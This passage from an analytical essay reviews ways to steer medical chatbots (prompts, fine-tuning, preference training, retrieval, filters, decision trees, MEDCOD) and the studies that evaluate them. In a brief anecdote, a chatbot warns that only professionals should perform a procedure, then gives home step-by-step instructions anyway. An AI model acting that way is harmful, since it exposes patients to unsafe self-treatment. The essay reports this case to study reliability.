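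In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised concerns about the pilot in a letter to the Office, signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). TechTarget reports that the department stressed that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could neither start nor change a treatment. That was correct for the first stage, but it doesn't settle what happens once physicians no longer review every recommendation.

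The legal position is also unclear. State and federal law technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The system analyses photographs of patients' faces and deals directly with patients, so it would be hard to fit into the exemption for decision support.

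According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford University, found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic pilot. But she criticised the contract as unclear about the company's responsibility if an AI error injures a patient. Nolla's later contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for such harm in its terms of service. It also requires all parties to sign any change to the treatment proposal and its safety protocol. NEDA says Cass never sought this kind of consent.

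Sign-off on protocol changes doesn't necessarily cover changes to the model. Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates to its safety settings and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes in training. By the tenth month, patients may therefore be using a different system from the one physicians checked at the start, yet all patients count toward the schedule, whichever version they used. After each substantial update, the company should at least rerun a fixed set of test consultations, and for riskier medicines it should restart the patient count.

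## How far instructions, further training and filters can steer a chatbot

The 2022 argument depends on the assumption that a clinic can't steer an end-to-end chatbot well enough without a separate dialogue policy. Many developers would now disagree. A current model will usually follow an instruction such as "ask about fast breathing before you give advice", which makes a separate policy look unnecessary.

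Google has tested written instructions with real patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned adults in the United States to different versions of a chatbot that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Every version ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the prompt differed. The control version had a short prompt to answer health questions without giving medical advice. The others had a written workflow that told the chatbot to gather context, explain what to expect, give general information, suggest questions for the doctor and summarise. Three doctors who did not know the study's design rated 272 finished conversations, and patients answered a survey after 460 conversations.

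| Measure | Short prompt | Written workflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors rated the gathering of context comprehensive | 63.9% | 74.6% |
| Doctors rated every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |
| Patients felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |

Of the four differences, only the one in safety is small enough to be chance. Instructions can clearly improve a consultation. But even with the workflow, the doctors found that the chatbot had gathered too little context in a quarter of the conversations they read. They read only finished conversations, and about 42% of all conversations ended early. Google wanted just enough context to tailor the advice, so this shortfall matters less than it would in a chatbot that decides whether a feverish child needs a doctor.

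The experiment only partly supports the objection. Developers can give a chatbot an agenda without building a new component, but the chatbot still did better because of the agenda.

### Six ways to steer

| Method | What it changes | What it does best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | The text before the conversation | Fast revision, tone, a rough agenda | The model can depart from them |
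| Fine-tuning | The weights, using example replies | Manner and typical replies | Other answers change too |
| Preference training | The weights, using judgments of replies | Habits that are hard to write down | It raises average quality without fixing a rule |
| Retrieval | The documents the model reads | Up-to-date, approved content | The model still writes the answer |
| Internal changes | The activations | Making refusals more or less likely | Poor at correcting missed hazards |
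| Output filter | Whether a reply reaches the patient | Limits on scope | Omissions and false alarms |

An instruction is additional input to the model. If $u$ is the clinic's text and $s$ the conversation, the model computes $p(t \mid u, s)$ instead of $p(t \mid s)$. This makes forbidden replies less likely but not impossible. The parent's messages are part of the same input and can make those replies more likely. Duke University School of Medicine describes a user who asked how to perform a medical procedure at home. The chatbot warned that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions.

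Instructions are easy to revise, but their effect depends on the model. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) reports that prompts for a questionnaire chatbot that worked with GPT-4o failed or needed adjustment with GPT-5. The paper recommends using a fixed, dated version of a model and retesting whenever the supplier may have changed it without notice.

Fine-tuning teaches by example, as Therabot's team did with its invented therapy sessions. Preference training uses judgments instead. In one common form, doctors compare two replies, and a second model learns to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts their choices:

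$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a question about breathing scores 2 and advice to rest scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of doctors will prefer the question. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores. This can correct its tendency to imitate the typical doctor, because a good question can score highly even if few doctors would have typed it. But the training turns a ban on antibiotics into a low score for recommending them, and the chatbot may still recommend them occasionally.

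Training can make a chatbot ask more questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, used prompts and reinforcement learning to make Gemini 2.5 Flash ask for context before settling on an answer. In the study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this chatbot and the ordinary model, in random order. They preferred the modified chatbot for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions and how well it fitted their situation. It also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, and this layout may explain part of the preference. These results reflect patients' impressions, and in Google's later experiment such impressions had no significant correlation with doctors' ratings of the same conversations.

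A clinic that rents a model doesn't control most of its training. EMARKETER reports that when researchers put medical queries to models released between 2022 and 2025, the share of answers with a warning, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor, fell from 26% to 1% over that period. Some of those warnings may have been useless, but a clinic that relied on them would have lost them without choosing to.

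Retrieval gives the model approved documents to answer from, so a clinic can change a guideline by replacing a file. The model can still misread the right passage. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model answered 86.4% of dermatology questions correctly when it cited up to five passages. Researchers then gave 46 physicians the model's answers and citations, including some chosen because they were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but also led some to accept its mistakes. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management* found that a retrieval system was more reliable than ChatGPT but still gave missing or contradictory answers.

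Changing activations directly is currently the least useful of the six methods for a clinic, because even the best setting in Basu and colleagues' experiment left most of the missed hazards uncorrected.

An output filter checks a finished reply before the patient sees it. It can be a list of drug names or a second language model, like the guard model that keeps individualized advice out of g-AMIE's messages. Suppose a chatbot names a prescription drug in one reply in 200, and the filter catches nine in ten of these. Then one reply in 2,000 reaches the patient with a prescription drug named in it, and about 99% of 20-reply consultations contain no such reply. But if the filter also blocks 1% of harmless replies at random, it needlessly interrupts about 18% of consultations of that length.

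Filters work best for blocking things a chatbot must never say. If a chatbot must ask a parent whether a child is breathing fast before giving advice, a filter enforcing that rule has to detect whether the parent has already mentioned fast breathing and whether the chatbot's reply counts as advice. A filter that keeps track of this has a dialogue state, and one that sends the chatbot back to ask the question has begun to act as a dialogue policy.

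### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test models' replies in realistic health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a later Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. For the feverish child, one criterion might be that the reply asks about breathing. Another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether a reply meets each criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

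HealthBench scores rose quickly. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32, and o3 scored 0.60 the following spring. In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on this benchmark even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access.

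These results are strong evidence that models now write good medical replies, but weaker evidence that a model obeys a particular rule, because a reply can earn most of its points and still omit the most important question. *ClinConsensus* tries to correct for this by giving no credit to a reply that meets too few of its criteria. *GAPS* (2025) objects instead that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted the criteria without any formal link to medical evidence.

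An average also hides variation between answers to the same message. To measure it, researchers generate $n$ replies, sort their scores from lowest, $x_1$, to highest, $x_n$, and compute the expected worst score in a random selection of $k$:

$$\text{Worst at } k = \sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} x_i \, \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose a chatbot answers the parent ten times, and nine replies score 0.8 while one scores 0.1. The average score is 0.73. A random selection of five replies includes the bad one half the time, so the lowest score in a selection averages 0.45, which is the worst at 5. The worst at 10 is 0.1 because it covers all ten replies.

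The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third below their averages, and that the models were unreliable in emergencies and in seeking context. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) separately tested models on 60 cases, with ten replies to each. The score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third at $k = 10$, while those of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds.

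Any system whose answers vary will score lower on this measure as $k$ grows, as would doctors, and a patient gets only one reply rather than the worst of ten. But a clinic with thousands of patients will eventually send some of them the rare bad replies, and models with similar averages can differ greatly in how often they give such replies. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such differences between models with similar scores on a general safety benchmark.

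*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model by combining 60 invented patients with 30 descriptions of symptoms in Japanese. Settings that nearly eliminated randomness made the model's advice more consistent, but it still underrated symptoms that suggest a dangerous condition.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

A patient rarely puts everything in the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting ordinary tasks into pieces. One was an arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will take the boy to get ready, then reveals over several messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

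Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score fell from about 90% when the model got everything at once to 65% when the facts came one at a time. Scores fell even in conversations with only two messages. Over repeated runs of each task, the best runs got only slightly worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs grew considerably. The models tended to guess at missing facts, offer a full solution too early and then stick to it. A medical chatbot with this habit might advise rest after a parent's first message and keep giving that advice when the parent mentions fast breathing in the third.

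None of these tasks was medical. They included writing computer code and database queries, and the newest models tested were from the Gemini 2.5 generation. The researchers also didn't tell the models what kind of conversation to expect, whereas a clinic would. On the other hand, the simulated users always supplied every necessary fact in the end, which real patients don't always do.

Medical researchers have begun to look for the same problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' follow-up questions to measure how much answers deteriorate over a conversation and how often one error leads to another. It can test, for example, whether a model changes its advice when a patient says in her third message that she is pregnant. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) examines chatbots that collect information from patients after treatment. The simplest design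 gives a model the whole form and lets it run the conversation, but the model can lose or invent information over many turns, so the paper proposes a modular system instead.

Training that rewards a model for whole consultations, as Google's did in *ResidencyRL*, should help prevent premature answers because they can lower the model's score.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergency cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, which produced 960 replies. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated the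 urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases.

ChatGPT's advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care when the case included someone playing down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Messages offering help in a crisis appeared in some cases of suicidal thoughts and not in others, so a built-in safeguard can be unreliable. In one case described by Digital Health Insights, the chatbot identified signs of early respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting.

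The 52% figure is much less reliable than it looks. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it comes from 33 of 64 replies about four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The original prompt also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions.

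They gave the 60 cases to six 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case, the answer format or both. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Emergencies underrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
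| As a patient might write | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Every prose answer counted as underrating an emergency was classified as advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but most gave more urgent advice than that category suggests. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take readings. A physician who reviewed 23 of the answers considered 20 safe, and didn't share the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

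Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that a one-message test can't show how a conversation would end. But about 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have, while only 37% included a direct question to the patient. A conditional answer leaves the patient to do the last step of triage. "Go to hospital if he is breathing fast" is good advice for a parent who can recognise fast breathing. A chatbot with a fixed agenda would ask about his breathing, then give one recommendation based on the answer.

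The same paper has some of the best evidence that instructions can work. When the researchers told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how urgently it needs attention, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable advice in 90.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 88.3%. They tried this only once per case, so the exact figures could easily change.

A chatbot needs to recognise emergencies without treating nearly every case as one. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies in one set of tests. But they chose the right level of urgency in only 42.0% and 45.5% of cases overall, and on average rated cases too urgent. Instructing a chatbot to be careful could produce the same result.

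### When members of the public use the chatbot

All these tests give the model a description that somebody else has prepared. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at the University of Oxford in which 1,298 people had to prepare the description themselves. The researchers chose participants to resemble the adult population of the United Kingdom. Each participant read about a medical situation written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants then had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

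Some participants used a chatbot, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Command R+, according to *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which reuses some of the conversations. The study included ten situations and 1,800 conversations in all.

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and the right next step in 56% when the researchers gave them the situations directly. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in about 34% of cases and the right next step in 44%. They did worse than the control group at identifying the condition and no better at deciding what to do.

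Information got lost at several points in the conversations. Participants often left out details because they didn't know the model needed them, and the models sometimes misunderstood what participants did write. Digital Health Insights reports that the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and that participants listed an average of 1.33 afterwards. So people often had to pick the right answer from a list that also contained wrong ones, and some failed to notice or remember it. According to Nature Asia (2026), a closer reading of 30 conversations also found misleading or false statements by the models.

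Small differences in wording could be dangerous. One participant, given the headache case, in which the patient has bleeding around the brain, described a "terrible headache". GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. That advice could kill such a patient. Another participant sent a very similar message and got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

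The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better and push harder for an answer than someone who had read about one. But the comparison with the models' own performance is fair, because both had the same text to work from. The experiment also included simulated participants, whose results didn't predict the failures seen with real people. This is a reason for caution about chatbots trained only with simulated patients.

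The more serious objection is that the models are old. All three date from 2024, and GPT-4o scored about half as high on HealthBench as o3, which came out a year later. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, Rebecca Payne, a general practitioner who led the medical side of the experiment, replies that triage tests of newer models suggest the same problems remain. This is weak evidence because those tests had no human users and their results depend heavily on the test format, as the dispute over ChatGPT Health shows.

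No one seems to have fully repeated the Oxford study with 2026 models yet. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used such models but did not include members of the public. Tan and colleagues had real patients and a somewhat newer model than the Oxford team, but their chatbot prepared people for a visit and made no diagnosis, so there was no correct answer to compare with. Results from medical students suggest that much depends on the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on cases with or without a language model. Those with it chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a good answer, both of which the Oxford participants found difficult.

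### What better models fix and what an agenda would add

Better models clearly fail less often for lack of medical knowledge, and they make better use of the information they have. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested chatbots that handle patients' requests and can see the patients' records. Weaker models tended to complete a request without checking it against the patient's other medicines and conditions, while the leading models made these checks several times more often. Newer models would probably also misunderstand fewer of the Oxford participants' messages.

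Missing information is a different problem, because a model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions unless it asks. Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee good questions, according to research cited in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026). Among the models in the triage test, the share of prose answers with a direct question ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. Whether a chatbot asks a parent about breathing therefore depends partly on which model the clinic uses. This failure does come from having no fixed agenda, and it is the one a dialogue policy is best suited to fix.

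An agenda would have helped the Oxford participants who left things out. For the headache, it could have required the chatbot to ask how suddenly the pain began, however the person described it. It would have helped less with people who received the right answer and overlooked it, although a policy that ended with one clear recommendation might have helped them too. These are predictions, since the experiment did not test such a chatbot. Training a model to ask more questions, as Google did, could bring some of the same benefit, but the clinic would still have to measure how often it asked the necessary ones.

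A fixed agenda also loses information when a patient volunteers something it doesn't cover. Suppose the parent adds that the boy hasn't had a wet nappy since yesterday, a sign of dehydration. A system whose list covers only fever, cough and breathing has nowhere to record this and would go on to its next question. A general language model would very likely pick this up. A longer list helps only with the facts its designers thought of, and makes the consultation more tedious for patients to whom the extra questions don't apply.

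Some developers therefore let patients write freely but have a separate program make the decisions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compares two products from the company Infermedica that use the same probabilistic program for medical reasoning. One uses a fixed questionnaire and the other a conversation with a language model. Even when patients write freely, a symptom they volunteer affects the decision only if the program can represent it.

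Researchers haven't tested the older, rigid tools very thoroughly either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, all of tools that used rules or decision trees. The largest study recruited 4,456 people but could assess safety in only 126 of them.

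## Systems in which experts fix what is said

Woebot, a chatbot for people with low mood or anxiety, is also rigid but has a better record of testing. Its designers wrote its messages in advance, drawing on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Two later systems from the telehealth company Curai kept experts in charge of the content but left more of the work to trained models.

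| System | What experts write | What a trained model decides | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woebot | The messages and the order in which they can follow each other | Which branch a typed answer belongs to | The user ends up on the wrong branch |
| Classification as Decoder | 187 replies | Which reply fits the conversation | A sound reply comes at the wrong moment |
| MEDCOD | A database of diseases and findings | The wording of each question | The question asks about something else |

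### Woebot's decision tree

A decision tree consists of prepared messages, called nodes, and rules for which node comes next. Woebot opens by asking what is going on and how the user feels, and offers words or emojis as answers. Someone who picks "anxious" gets help with the event worrying them. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) explains that users could also type their answers, and that at certain nodes a language-processing program used the text to choose the branch.

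If $n_t$ is the current node and $x_t$ the user's answer, the next node is

$$n_{t+1} = \delta\big(n_t,\; g(n_t, x_t)\big)$$

Here $g$ assigns the user's answer to a branch, and $\delta$ is the experts' table of what follows each branch. If the user presses a button, assigning the answer requires no interpretation.

Suppose a clinic built a tree for the feverish two-year-old and required it to ask about fast breathing before giving advice. An engineer could list every path through the tree and confirm that each one asks about breathing before giving advice. Barring a software fault, the rule would hold in every consultation, a guarantee that test conversations can't offer. But if the parent typed "a bit quick, maybe", $g$ could still select the wrong branch.

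Trees also grow quickly. With three branches at every node, ten exchanges produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. Designers therefore let branches rejoin, so people with different problems read the same messages.

### What Woebot's trials found

Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students to use Woebot for two weeks or read an e-book about depression. Afterwards, on a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 and the e-book group averaged 13.7, a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. The e-book contained no CBT, so we can't tell from the trial whether the conversation helped or just the CBT material. About 31% of the e-book group also dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group.

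When the researchers asked what was worst about Woebot, ten participants said it failed to understand some answers or got confused by unexpected ones. Four complained of conversations that went in loops.

A later trial, *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Gleason, Flom and colleagues, 2025), tested a version of Woebot for teenagers against a harder comparison, four one-hour sessions of online group CBT. The participants were 141 patients of a children's hospital without active safety concerns. After four weeks, depression scores were 0.67 points lower in the Woebot group than in the CBT group on a 24-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.30 points lower to 0.82 higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to call Woebot no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of 2 points. They could, even with fewer patients than the 260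 they had planned to enrol. Every participant received some treatment, so the trial can't show how many would have improved without any.

*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 trials of CBT chatbots, including three of Woebot. Thirteen trials used only chatbots that select from prepared replies. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.36 standard deviations more than the control conditions. The effect on anxiety was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Eight trials met fewer than three of six quality criteria. Prepared replies therefore probably help people with depression somewhat, but less than CBT in general, for which the paper cites an effect of 0.79.

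Woebot's makers also measured the drawbacks of its rigid design. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 160 adults used either a rules-based Woebot or one in which a 2022 OpenAI model wrote replies within the same programme. In both versions, Woebot told users how it had understood their problem and asked whether that was right. Users said it was in 98% of cases with the generative version and 69% with the rules-based one. The two groups were about equally satisfied overall.

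In the generative version, one classifier screened messages for signs of danger, and those it flagged never reached the language model. Another screened for off-topic messages. A program then checked each generated reply for banned words and correct format. Company staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language or answer to an off-topic question. They disliked four replies. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed in Spanish, and the fourth told a hungover user that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

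No failures in 2,207 replies is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.14% per reply. The evidence is weaker when counted by user, because no failures among 81 people is compatible with a rate of almost 4%. The trial also excluded people with a recent suicide attempt and was too small for firm comparisons between the versions.

Still, a gap of 29 percentage points in understanding is large, and understanding was where the tree was weakest. The rules-based Woebot had to sort each problem into a category before it could respond, and users rejected the result nearly a third of the time. A developer could let a language model do the sorting and keep the prepared replies, which would address most of the weakness without giving up control over the text.

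### Why the app closed

According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), Woebot Health announced in April 2025 that it would retire its app on 30 June. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. These requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI, and the FDA then had no guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine working on a new product that the FDA would not regulate.

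Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, identify a second cause of the closure, the general preference for more adaptive, generative systems. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves a harmful reply or a failed trial, so the closure is poor evidence against decision trees as treatment. But it suggests that a company gains little commercially from being able to show a regulator every message its chatbot can send.

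### Classification as Decoder

Writing a tree for all of primary care would be an enormous job. Shleifer, Chablani and colleagues (2019), in *Classification as Decoder*, avoided it by collecting replies that doctors on a primary care app had already written. Their system reads the conversation and suggests one of these replies, which a doctor can then send to the patient. They built the collection in five steps:

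1. They took the 100,000 most recent conversations, removed names and punctuation, and kept the replies that occurred more than once. This left 60,000.
2. Comparing every reply with every other would have taken about 1.8 billion comparisons. They instead used four programs that represent sentences as lists of numbers, and picked out each reply's nearest neighbours. This produced a million pairs.
3. BERT, a language model trained for this purpose on pairs of questions from the website Quora, estimated the probability that the two replies in a pair meant the same.
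4. A clustering program merged two groups only if every reply in one was at least 75% similar to every reply in the other. It produced 40,000 small clusters, the largest with just ten replies.
5. One person went through the 3,000 most frequent clusters and merged those that a doctor could use interchangeably. After three hours there were 187 classes.

Three hours for 3,000 clusters is 3.6 seconds each, which is fast for medical content. But the system sends only one stored text per class, and a doctor could read all 187 carefully in an afternoon.

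The researchers then trained a classifier on 72,981 examples of a conversation followed by a reply from one of the classes. For a conversation $s$ it computes

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in \{1, \ldots, 187\}} p_\theta(c \mid s)$$

and the program suggests the text stored for class $\hat{c}$. This system makes one choice per reply, not one per token, so it can't introduce a typing error or an invented dose along the way.

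Experts can edit the stored texts at any time. In the paper's example, an expert changes the recommended amount of sleep from 6–8 hours to 7–9, and the system immediately gives the new advice wherever it would have given the old. Nobody has to retrain the classifier, because it predicts a class number and does not take the stored text as input.

Editing a response changes its wording but not which users receive it. Suppose the response for one class advises rest for a child with a fever, and a new guideline requires children under a certain age to see a doctor. An editor can rewrite the response, but every parent who would have received the old advice will now receive the new advice, whatever the child's age. To give younger children's parents a different response, someone has to split the class, relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

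The classifier still chooses replies by imitating doctors, so it still favours what most of them typed. It keeps no dialogue state, and its log can record which class it chose and with what probability, but not why. The system therefore gives much better control over content than an end-to-end chatbot does, but its decisions are hardly any easier to explain.

To test it, doctors compared its suggestions and a generative model's with what the original doctor had written in 775 conversations held back from training.

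| Compared with the doctor's reply | Generative model | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | 56% | 71% |
| Different but better | 1% | 6% |
| Different but equally good | 25% | 11% |
| Worse | 18% | 12% |

The classifier did better, but it was compared with a 2019 model, and a current one would be much harder to beat. "Worse" also covers everything from a clumsy sentence to dangerous advice, and the paper doesn't distinguish between them. Replies such as "Take care!" count as much as a question about chest pain.

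At 12% per reply, the classifier would be unfit to talk to patients alone. If errors were independent, only 53% of consultations with five replies would be free of worse replies. The researchers instead gave its suggestions to doctors, and found that its probabilities were a fairly good guide to when to suggest nothing. On the half of cases where it was most confident, bad suggestions fell from 11% to below 2%, so at least 20% of suggestions in the other half were bad. Withholding those is easy when a doctor is there to write the reply, but a chatbot without a doctor would need another way to handle half of its messages.

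The 187 classes cover more of what doctors say than the share of labelled replies suggests. About 90% of the replies in the data are unlabelled, but this means only that they don't exactly duplicate a reply in the classes, and many give the same message in different words. In the test, about 91% of the doctors' replies were unlabelled, yet the evaluators judged 71% of the suggestions equivalent to the doctor's reply. Even if the classifier matched every labelled reply, it must also have matched about two thirds of the unlabelled ones.

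The human work was essential. When the person spent only 20 minutes and produced 40 classes, 38% of suggestions were bad. Automatic clustering into nearly 900 classes, which nobody checked, gave 34% bad suggestions. Each method was tested on only 100 cases, but both rates are too far above 11% for the difference to be chance.

### MEDCOD and its control codes

In 2019 Shleifer and colleagues rejected a full catalogue of symptoms and diagnoses as too cumbersome, but two years later three of them helped to build *MEDCOD* around one. MEDCOD takes a patient's history by asking questions that mostly need only a yes or no. Its database covers 830 diseases and 2,052 findings, which include symptoms, signs and facts such as age. For each linked disease and finding, it records how strongly the finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have the finding. A team of medical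 experts keeps the database up to date, an expense that developers of policies learned from data hope to avoid.

Each turn works like this:

1. A conversation tracker stores the patient's age, sex, reason for the visit and reported findings. This is the dialogue state.
2. The expert system computes a differential diagnosis from these facts and picks the next finding to ask about. This is the dialogue policy.
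3. A classifier picks a tone: a neutral acknowledgement, empathy, an apology for a personal question, or none.
4. The wording module, a fine-tuned language model called DialoGPT, writes the question.

The expert system and the tone classifier direct the wording module through control codes, which are labels in its input, one for the finding and one for the tone. The module was trained on 143,600 short exchanges with such labels and learned which kinds of sentences go with each label. Like written instructions, the codes make the module much more likely to ask about the right finding, but it may still ask about a different one.

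The codes strongly affect the module's output. When the researchers supplied findings absent from the module's training data, it generated "Have you been bitten by a spider recently?" for "spider bite" and "Have you lost your phone?" for "lost my phone". The second question shows that the module follows its code even when the result makes no medical sense.

To teach the module varied wording, the researchers had GPT-3 rephrase the experts' standard questions. Medical professionals judged 78% of the new versions correct, and the researchers discarded the rest. Some of the rejected versions had subtle faults, such as "Are you sleepy?", which refers to the present moment, although the finding is sleepiness that comes and goes throughout the day.

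### How MEDCOD performed

In the main evaluation, five medical professionals played patients with 30 common complaints. Each talked to two versions of the system at once and gave both the same answers. One version was the full MEDCOD, and the other had learned only one expert-written question per finding. The professionals then judged which version a new patient would prefer. In 90 comparisons, they chose the full version 49 times and the fixed wording 16 times, and rated the two equal 25 times. When they preferred the fixed wording, it was often because MEDCOD had added an unnecessary "okay" or "thanks".

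The same expert system picked the questions for both versions, so this result is only about style. It is also based on professionals' guesses about patients. In a second test, five professionals rated individual questions from 1 to 5 in 100 situations.

| Version | Medical accuracy | Fluency | Empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One expert question per finding | 4.96 | 4.94 | 2.77 |
| Varied wording, no tone | 4.88 | 4.83 | 2.81 |
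| Full MEDCOD | 4.87 | 4.73 | 3.89 |

The full version gained more than a point for empathy and lost less than a tenth of a point for accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the varied wording does no significant harm. The average accuracy score of 4.87 isn't enough to establish this. It could mean that 13% of the ratings were 4 and the rest 5, which would be harmless, or that 3% were 1 and the rest 5. If 3% of questions missed their target, about a quarter of ten-question consultations would be disrupted. A clinic would need to know how many questions asked about the wrong thing, which the paper doesn't report.

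### When the question doesn't match the decision

MEDCOD gives a hypothetical example of how the split between content and wording can fail. If the target is "abdominal pain", the module may ask "Is your belly hurting?" but must not ask "Do you have severe abdominal pain?"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the patients in question have appendicitis. Abdominal pain occurs in 90% of them and in 30% of the others. A patient with mild pain who hears the right question answers yes, and the probability of appendicitis rises to

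$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%$$

If the module asks about severe pain, the same patient truthfully answers no. The tracker records abdominal pain as absent, and the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 3\%$$

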